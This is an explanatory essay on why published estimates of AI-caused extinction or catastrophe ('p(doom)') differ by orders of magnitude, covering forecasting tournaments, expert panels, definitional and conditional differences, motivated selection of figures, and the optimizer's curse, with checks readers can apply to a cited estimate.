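# How arguments about AI risk pick from estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

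## The published estimates and how far apart they are

Researchers, forecasters, company heads and members of the public have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates are informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term started on internet forums and reached newspapers in 2023, when well-known AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about the technology. People define doom differently and give estimates for different time periods. The published estimates range from under one in a million to over 99%.

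In 2022 the median superforecaster (a person with a top record in short-range forecasting tournaments) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the organisers of the tournament that produced the figure. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and related risks, polled attendees. The median of the 59 answers they published was 25%. Writers can quote either figure accurately, so those who think governments are overreacting can cite the superforecasters and those who want emergency legislation can cite the safety leaders.

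The safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters'. Only part of that gap is real disagreement about AI. The summit's question covered "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", which is broader than extinction, and did not restrict the cause to AI. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and added a significant chance of disempowerment. The two groups also answered more than three years apart, and AI advanced in between. Finally, people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, so a poll of safety leaders will come out high whatever the actual risk is.

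### Reading the numbers

A probability of 20% means one chance in five. Odds express the same belief as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The two scales nearly coincide for small probabilities. For example, 0.38% is about 1 in 263, or odds of 1 to 262. They differ widely near certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it raises the odds roughly tenfold, from 99 to 1 up to 999 to 1.

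An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of 1,000. Such gaps are easy to miss when the estimates are small percentages. For example, 0.1% is 1,000 times as large as 0.0001%, but both look close to zero.

Group results are usually reported as a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is the ordinary average. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 90%. The median is 1%, but the mean is a little over 19%, almost entirely because of the 90% answer. The same thing happens in real surveys. When AI researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in 2023, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, more than three times as high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those results with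 answers to an adapted version of the question from the audience at a Harvard event. The audience's median fell in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median, and its mean of 50.5% fell in the same band.

The event being estimated matters as much as the average estimate. Extinction means that everyone, or nearly everyone, dies. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, even if billions of people go on living. In *The Precipice* (2020), the source of some of the most quoted figures in the field, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower event with a deadline twenty years earlier. A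 reader who saw the figure only there would not know that the event and the deadline had changed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June through October 2022. It is the most elaborate attempt so far to get careful estimates from people who disagree, and both camps quote it. Bridget Williams, in another post co-written with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses the two numbers, but its own results include 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so Williams's count is right.

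Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then placed them in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the groups mixed, so that superforecasters and experts could try to persuade each other. The process had four stages, and people typically spent dozens of hours on it. Each team also wrote a wiki with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the plausible reasons for a higher or lower one, and the points its members could not settle.

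It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves in 2100, or when nobody would be alive to be paid if they were wrong. For every question with a deadline after 2030, FRI instead used reciprocal scoring: forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. FRI also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. It is unknown whether people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also more accurate about the distant future. In the XPT, they tended to give lower estimates. The median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts (only five people). Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another,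 which may only mean that they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

The tournament's main AI results are median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction. FRI defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
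| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

These twelve numbers come from the same tournament, summer and set of definitions, yet the largest is 120,000 times the smallest. The gap between the groups also depends on the deadline. The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100 and 200 times for extinction by 2030.

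The 3% deserves some caution because it is the median of 29 people who were not a random sample. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the full expert sample had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI extinction is a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 0.38% has a weakness too, because forecasting stopped a month before ChatGPT came out, and superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress by more than the experts did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

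### The spread inside each group

A median doesn't show how far apart the estimates are. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, a spread of eleven orders of magnitude, even excluding those who answered exactly zero. At least eight of the eleven lie below the median of 0.38%, because the maximum possible probability, 100%, is only 2.4 orders of magnitude above it. The group whose view is published as "0.38%" therefore includes some people who think extinction is a serious possibility and others who think it is almost impossible.

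The spread of eleven orders of magnitude depends on only two answers, the highest and the lowest. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a more robust measure. Among superforecasters and domain experts combined, excluding the seven who answered zero, it ran from about one in a million to 37%, which is still a factor of nearly 400,000.

The AI experts were closer together on 2100. Apart from two very low outliers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their answers for 2030 were also widely scattered, from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, an essay by titotal, a blogger who has worked through the tournament's raw data. The safety leaders polled in 2026 agreed more closely. Half of them answered between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. They may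 agree that closely because they know the subject, or because anyone with a very low estimate would not have been in the group.

Other published figures fall in between. Hadshar's post lists an estimate by a writer named Fodor, who put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, in the same table as Ord's 10%. According to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)*, the mean forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 5% in March 2026, with about three of those percentage points due to AI.

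Estimates from named individuals extend the range further at the top. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from the gap between two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at effectively zero. Lists often give LeCun's estimate as "less than 0.01%", but a list-maker derived that figure from his remark that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. Taking 0.01% at face value, Yampolskiy's probability is 9,900 times LeCun's, and his odds are almost a million times LeCun's. Yampolskiy has also given a figure of 99.999999%, which raises his probability by less than one percentage point but multiplies the odds by about another million.

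Others fall between these two, including Bengio, at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 25%. Amodei's number was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of such figures, warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom differ between entries. Ranking these people by their numbers is therefore less informative than it seems.

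### Why the estimates spread so far

The estimates differ so much partly because of the scale. titotal asks readers to guess the population of Tanzania without looking it up. Most people don't know it, but they do know that it is between 10,000 and 20 billion, which limits how wrong they can be. A probability can be one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and people have no everyday knowledge to help them judge when an answer is too low to be plausible. The answer format also matters, since members of the public gave enormously lower figures when FRI asked for "1 in X" instead of a percentage.

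Data of the right kind could set a lower bound on the estimates, but none exist. Terrorism shows how much data would be needed. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 attacks across fifty years and found that death tolls follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. titotal extended that pattern to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over fifty years, but advised readers not to take the number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude of death tolls, and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the trend line would cut the answer by a factor of 1,000 or more. The exponent, which sets how steeply the line falls, also moved between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes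 the result by a factor of 10 to the power 10.5, or about 30 billion.

AI has caused few deaths to count, and counting them would reveal little about the risk, because the worry is about systems that do not exist yet. Forecasters also cannot learn from their mistakes in the usual way. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

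With nothing to extrapolate from, many people break the problem into steps and multiply their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a much-cited report on the danger from power-seeking AI, gave 65% to the relevant systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% to some of the deployed systems seeking power in ways that do great damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Together they give about 14%, and further steps bring the chance of existential catastrophe down to 5%. If a second person worked through six such steps and chose half the first person's probability each time, no single disagreement would look serious, but the final answers would differ by a factor of 64 (2 to the sixth power). That is about the gap between the superforecasters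 and the safety leaders.

Disagreements usually don't all point the same way, so some of them cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so independent errors add up on a logarithmic scale. The typical total error on that scale grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each of six steps is typically off by a factor of three, the product is typically off by a factor of about 15. Sums of many independent errors tend towards a bell curve, so the products tend towards a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted in orders of magnitude. Estimates built this way should be scattered much like those in the XPT.

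Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also push everyone's estimates in the same direction. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he faced six hurdles with a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next. If the chance had been 50% at the first hurdle and 90% at each later one, the answer would have been close to 30%. Estimates that multiply the steps leading to an AI disaster also depend on how much each step raises the chance of the next, and two people who disagree about that can differ by an order of magnitude while agreeing about nearly everything else.

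Some habits of mind instead make estimates too high. People who know little about a subject often think it modest to avoid extreme numbers, so they say 5%. titotal gives the example of the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years. That chance is nearer 1 in 14,000, so 5% is too high by almost three orders of magnitude. Once a respected person has said 5%, others use it as the starting point for their own estimates.

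titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse than to inform. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, defends collecting them. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger argues that people who debate policy already rely on some belief about the size of the risk, and that a stated number at least lets others see where they start. Karger also concedes that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities well. Both of them could be right. A number can be a good record of what someone believes and a poor guide to what will happen.

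### Disagreement, misquotation and motivated selection

People can differ by a factor of hundreds without being careless or dishonest. After the XPT, FRI brought together 22 people in two camps, one with an estimate of 25% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and the other with 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger judges that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The institute also looked for events due by 2030 that would bring the camps together, and the best one it found could be expected to close about one percentage point of the gap. Yet both camps put the chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at around 90%. Asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30% and the worried camp 40%. Much of the apparent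 250-fold disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing. Each side can give reasons for its number and would give the same number to an audience that disliked it.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find the lack of movement in the tournament's forecasts hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence impartially. They find it easier to explain if participants were looking for confirmation of their views on questions where no embarrassing result was due in their lifetimes. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. If that explanation is right, bias influenced some of the estimates themselves, separately from any bias in how they are cited, and even a fair-minded writer can repeat it.

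A misquotation is an error about what a source contains, and people can make one without any motive. In the 2024 interview, Karger at one point recalled the XPT's figures for AI extinction by 2100 as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes, which Karger had given correctly earlier in the same conversation. The AI figures, which are easy to check in the report, are 3% and 0.38%.

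Motivated selection means choosing which published figure to cite, or how to combine several, because of the conclusion it supports. Checking the citation will not expose it. The superforecasters did say 0.38% and the safety leaders did say 25%, so a writer who cites either figure is reporting it correctly. Any fault lies in the writer's reason for choosing that figure and in leaving out the others.

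## Why a wide range invites selection, and how to recognise it

Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search for and weigh evidence in ways that favour it, but reach it only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

Writers can use a published estimate to justify the number they want to believe. Someone who hopes that AI is harmless might feel foolish claiming without support that the risk is one in a million, but can comfortably cite a forecaster who said so. If every published estimate were between 2% and 4%, no writer could cite one far from 3%.

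*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the research since Kunda and concludes that the basic effect is robust, because psychologists have reproduced it across many topics, designs and measures. Motivated reasoning seems especially common when information is ambiguous, and rewarding people for accuracy reduces it somewhat. Estimates of AI risk are very ambiguous, and forecasters can't yet be rewarded for accurate predictions about 2100.

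### Experiments on ambiguous information

*Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) reports four experiments in which people had uncertain private information and a motive to distort it when telling others. They stretched the values further when the information was vaguer, even when what they stood to gain or lose by misreporting stayed the same. The vagueness made a bigger stretch feel justifiable.

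People also deceive themselves about ambiguous odds. *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) describes a game in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money another player gets. Dictators could choose a fairly even split or an unfair one, which was less generous and made the other player's payment depend on a lottery with a 50% chance of paying out. They chose the unfair split more often when the lottery's odds were ambiguous than when the odds were known, which reversed people's usual dislike of unknown odds.

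In *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, Haisley and Weber's earlier version (2005), dictators also overrated the ambiguous lottery when asked what it was worth, although they earned money for accuracy. The bias disappeared when the experimenters held dictators to the attitude to ambiguity they had shown before they had anything to gain. *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, 2019) found that donors similarly used ambiguity about the costs or benefits of a gift as an excuse to give less.

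Experiments on numerical ranges are closer to the case of AI estimates. A forecast that gives only a lowest and a highest value leaves readers to guess how likely the values in between are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of these guesses, which varied a great deal. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, roughly as many people given a bare range thought all the values equally likely as thought the middle values likelier. About one in ten thought the values at the ends were likeliest. The answers were similar whether the range described a quantity, such as a temperature, or the probability of an event.

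Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, ran two studies to find out whether people interpret a range in the way that suits them. The ranges concerned climate change and American gun laws, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the climate case, people saw a range around the predicted average rise in global surface temperature. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that people who accepted climate change more often thought the middle or higher values were the most probable, while those who doubted it more often thought that all the values were equally probable or that the lower ones were more so. Two readers could therefore see the same honest range and each think it supported them.

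The effect remained after Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy (skill with numbers) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), so poor maths skills do not explain it. It weakened when they made the correct reading clear with a graph and a written explanation. EFSA notes that in one instance they described it as eliminated, although some people still thought the extreme values were more likely. A climate scientist can draw such a graph from a climate model, but there is no agreed curve for p(doom), so there is no correct reading to show people choosing between 0.38% and 25%.

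Some readers focus on one end of a range even when they are given a best estimate. The psychologists Johnson and Slovic told Americans that a chemical in drinking water carried a cancer risk that was most likely 1 in a million, but could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. EFSA reports that 22% focused on the highest value in Johnson and Slovic's research, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

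### Does skill with numbers help?

The evidence is mixed on whether readers who are good with numbers resist this. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues showed people a table of results with four numbers in it and asked what it implied. More numerate people did better when the table was about a skin cream. When the same data were about a gun ban, the answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate.

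Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 people six such tables each, at three levels of difficulty. People did better when the right answer suited their politics, but that advantage did not depend on numeracy or difficulty. However, the shortcut of comparing only two of the four numbers always gave the wrong answer on Kahan's tables, whereas a shortcut usually worked on Baker's. Kahan's team had also repeated its result with a large online sample. Numeracy may or may not make the bias worse, but neither team found that it removes the bias.

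People could also give these answers without any motive to favour one conclusion. Someone who already has good reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime should be suspicious of a single table that shows the opposite, much as a doctor doubts a surprising test result. People may also misunderstand the question and say what they believe overall instead of what the table showed. People's wishes usually match their beliefs, so both explanations predict the same answers. The climate result has this problem too, because people who accept climate change may expect more warming because of other evidence.

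In a 2024 experiment described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the effects of beliefs and desires. They asked participants what they believed about a policy and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some without seeing its results. Beliefs and desires both biased the judgments. The dictator games are better evidence of motive, because money was at stake and the bias vanished when the experimenters bound players to their earlier attitudes.

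### How much a writer gains by picking

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their estimates are drawn from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 0.1% with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. About two-thirds of such estimates fall between 0.01% and 1%. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. One standard deviation here is a factor of ten, so the typical highest estimate is 10 to the power 1.54, or about 35, times the centre, which is about 3.5%. The typical lowest is 35 times below the centre, at about 0.003%. Writers who want to alarm readers and writers who want to reassure them can therefore accurately cite estimates that differ by a factor of about 1,200.

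The gap widens as more estimates become available.

| Estimates to choose from | Typical highest | Typical lowest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.014% | 49 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.003% | 1,200 |
| 30 | 11% | 0.0009% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 32% | 0.0003% | 100,000 |

A standard deviation of one order of magnitude is a cautious assumption. The middle 90% of the XPT's non-zero forecasts covered about 5.6 orders of magnitude. If the forecasts followed a bell curve on a log scale, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude.

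Most writers will avoid the most extreme figure because it looks extreme, as we would expect from Kunda's account. But the second highest of ten estimates is typically 1% and the second lowest 0.01%, so two writers who each skip the most extreme figure on their side still end up a factor of 100 apart. A writer can also choose which average to quote. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median.

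A reader who knew the spread, and knew that a figure was the highest of ten estimates, could correct for the selection by dividing the figure by 35. The divisor would be about 7 for the highest of three and about 320 for the highest of a hundred, so the reader needs to know how many estimates the writer looked at, which writers seldom disclose.

### Selection without a motive

Published estimates can be lopsided even if everyone is honest. People who think the danger is negligible seldom work on it, which skews both the polls and the arguments. Someone who finds the case for AI extinction convincing may spend years improving it, answering objections and recruiting others. The arguments for concern become detailed and well rehearsed, while the best case against them may never be written. A fair-minded newcomer who reads everything available will find the case for concern better argued.

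Winning most of the arguments is weaker evidence than it feels to the winning side, because some of the people who could have argued back never took part. The better-argued side may still be right. Defenders of evolution are right, and they too have compiled long lists of replies to creationists.

Selection also affects who gives a number. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people who know something about AI put the risk at 0.01% and the other 400 put it at 10%. The median of the whole group is 0.01%. Now suppose that 5% of the first group and 30% of the second publish their estimates. That gives 30 answers of 0.01% and 120 answers of 10%, so the published median is 10%, which is 1,000 times the median of the whole group. This can happen even when every answer is sincere and the writer who quotes the median has not picked among the estimates.

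Selection can also bias estimates downward. If employees leave an AI company when they become worried about its products, a poll of the remaining staff will give a low estimate of the risk. Lists of estimates also leave out people who think the risk is serious but refuse to put a number on it.

### The optimizer's curse

A different kind of selection happens when people rank several dangers and concentrate on the top one. Suppose threat A has a 0.25% chance of destroying humanity and threat B has a 1% chance. An analyst overestimates A by a factor of eight, at 2%, and gets B nearly right, at 1.1%. The error puts A first. The top item on a list of uncertain estimates is likely to be there partly because someone overestimated it, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Bidders at auctions face a version of it and protect themselves by bidding less than they think an item is worth, because winning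 means that the other bidders valued it less.

A 2026 computer simulation shows how large the effect could be for existential risks. An imaginary researcher examines 100 threats whose true probabilities of causing extinction follow a power law with an exponent of 2, starting at one in ten million. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Estimates above 100% count as 100%. Over several thousand repetitions, the researcher overestimated the threat with the highest estimate by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, that threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity when its true chance was 0.00002%.

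A calculation by hand comes close to this result. The largest of 100 random errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre, which here means five orders of magnitude. The real differences between the threats, which the researcher is trying to detect, reduce this only a little because they are far smaller than the errors. A power law with an exponent of 2 puts 90% of the threats between one in ten million and one in a million.

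Other settings give very different answers. The typical overestimate falls to about 1,000 times with ten threats and rises to about a million times with 1,000 threats. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplies the overestimate by roughly 100. A lower exponent weakens the curse because it makes the most dangerous threats stand out more from the rest. Changing one setting is rarely enough to remove the curse. Even a researcher who underestimates every threat by an average factor of 1,000 still puts the top one about ten times too high. But a combination of favourable settings can turn the overestimate into an underestimate, and a combination of unfavourable ones raises it to a trillion times.

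The two most important assumptions are also hard to check. The simulation bases the size of the errors on how much experts disagree, which may be more or less than how far they are from the truth. The power law comes from subjects such as earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, where it describes large and small events of one kind. Applying it to the probabilities of extinction from completely different causes is a guess. The simulation also leaves out correlations between threats, and including them would probably make the overestimate smaller.

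AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war keep coming first in the rankings. If the curse explained everything, independent groups would each put a different threat at the top. Either the rankings reflect something real, or the people who make them have influenced one another. Influence is plausible because the field is small and closely connected, but the simulation cannot show which explanation is right.

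The curse also inflates estimates for speculative threats more than for well-studied ones. In another version of the simulation, the errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for 50 well-studied threats and two for 50 speculative ones. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, although the well-studied threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. Uncertainty alone could produce a gap of that size, but the simulation does not show that it did.

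People who estimate only the risk from AI have not ranked anything, so the curse does not apply to them directly. It can still affect their estimates if they start from an estimate by someone who did, or if they were asked about AI only because others had already ranked it highest.

The optimizer's curse is a good reason to lower an estimate that ranked highest among many uncertain ones, but it does not determine by how much. A sceptic who quotes the factor of 60,000 and leaves out the figures for the other settings is picking one figure from a range even wider than that of p(doom) estimates.

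### Four checks

Readers can test a cited estimate for selection by asking four questions:

1. What else did the same source offer?
2. What was left out?
3. Does the conclusion survive the swap?
4. Was the opposing figure held to the same standard?

The first question is usually the quickest to answer, because opening the source is enough to find an omission. A writer who cites the XPT for a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 has left out the AI experts' 3%, which appears in the same results. A writer who cites it for 12% has used the experts' figure for catastrophe, a broader event, and left out the 0.38%, which is about 32 times smaller.

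To find what a writer left out, a reader has to look beyond the source cited to other surveys, other groups and people who declined to answer. A short article cannot list every estimate, so an omission matters only if the missing figures would have changed a reader's impression. A writer who calls 5% "typical" can fairly leave out a survey that found 4%, but not several that found less than 0.5%.

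The swap means replacing the cited figure with a reputable one from the other side and running the argument again. Suppose a government will pay up to $10 million to save a life, and is considering a $10 billion programme that would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by 1% of its current level. With eight billion people alive and a risk of 3%, the programme saves 2.4 million lives on average, at about $4,200 each. With a risk of 0.38%, it saves about 300,000, at about $33,000 each. The programme is worth funding whichever of these two figures an advocate cites. With a risk of one in a million, it saves 80 lives at $125 million each, and the argument fails. The programme breaks even at a risk of about one in 80,000, so the debate should be about whether the risk is above or below that. The assumed 1% cut is also a guess, and should be tested in the same way.

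The question about standards matters because people tend to accept welcome information quickly and examine unwelcome information closely, as Hutmacher and colleagues explain. A critic might dismiss the 2026 poll of safety leaders because worried people chose that career, then accept the superforecasters' median without mentioning that superforecasters are also a small community and scored well partly by predicting each other. Both criticisms are fair, but making only one biases the comparison. Celniker and Ditto's experiment suggests a practical test, which is to judge the sample, the question and the deadline before looking at the number.

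A citation that fails all four checks is selective, but the writer may have had no ulterior motive. A writer might cite only the superforecasters' 0.38% because they think superforecasters are the best judges, because they want to block a law, or because they have never seen another estimate. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering", but paltering requires intent, which the published text seldom reveals. Better evidence of intent would be a private message that gave the reason for the choice, or a writer who praised a survey when its results were convenient and dismissed it when they were not.

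## Checking what a cited number measures

Before comparing two estimates of AI risk, a reader needs to know what event each one covers, by what deadline, and under what conditions, as well as who answered, how the researchers asked the question, and which kind of average the figure is. If any of these differ, the two numbers can be far apart even when the people who gave them agree completely about AI.

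Many recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers.

### The event

In LEAP's ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The same survey had a question about a much larger disaster, an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. For that event, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians:

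| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 62% is 62 times the slow-progress figure for 2050 and about 12 times the rapid-progress one, but the estimates are for very different events. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as 50. A software failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as the smaller event. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

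The word "catastrophic" can mislead even when a source defines it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. LEAP's experts gave at most a 1% chance of the catastrophe they were asked about happening by the same year.

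Most of that gap could come from the definitions. MIT FutureTech's severity table lists ten kinds of harm, and an outcome counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one of them. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a loss of more than $100 billion or a "total surveillance state". Even the death threshold is about 800 times lower than LEAP's. Saeri and colleagues point to their looser definition when they compare their results with the XPT, whose medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.35% or less.

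The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. For scale, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

A reader also can't add the two MIT and Queensland figures to get 42.5%, because an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both categories. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But they are probably correlated, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the result that way.

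Writers often leave out the definition when they reuse a figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) gave the study's definition, including the $100 billion threshold. Six weeks later, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) put a chart of the same figures in a section on how AI might kill everyone. The text around the chart does not give the definition, so a reader could easily take 21.5% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2030.

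### The condition

The 2% and the 10% in the table above are medians from the same experts for the same event and deadline. They differ because each assumes a different pace of AI progress. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. A writer who reports only that experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century leaves out the assumption of rapid progress that makes the figure higher.

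An overall estimate has to weight each scenario by its probability. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. This only illustrates the method, because LEAP also has a moderate scenario and a weighted average of group medians may not equal the group's median overall estimate.

The MIT and Queensland figures are also conditional. They assume "business as usual", meaning that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. When the experts instead assumed practical, cost-effective measures, both of the top figures fell to about 12%. The experts did not estimate which of the two futures is more likely, so neither set of figures is a forecast of what will happen.

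Conditions are easiest to miss in forecasts of dates. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the smaller harm event would happen by 2035, assuming it ever happens. Multiplying by the 62% chance that it ever happens gives about a 31% chance by 2035.

The same thing happened with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defines as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date is 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The institute's heading gives the 2050 date without the condition, but the text below it includes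 the condition.

### Who answered, and which average

For the smaller harm event, the median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. In the XPT, however, superforecasters gave much lower figures than AI experts for both catastrophe and extinction. A claim that superforecasters expect less harm from AI than experts do therefore needs to specify which harm.

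Labels for groups can also be too vague. Saeri and colleagues write that "forecasters" in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The word is accurate, because everyone in the tournament made forecasts, but 3% was the AI experts' median. A reader who knows the tournament for its superforecasters might attribute the 3% to them, although their median was 0.38%.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' own study needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The researchers acknowledge that people selected this way may worry more than other experts, especially about their own subject, and that the participants have no record of accurate forecasting. But a generalist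 forecaster might struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

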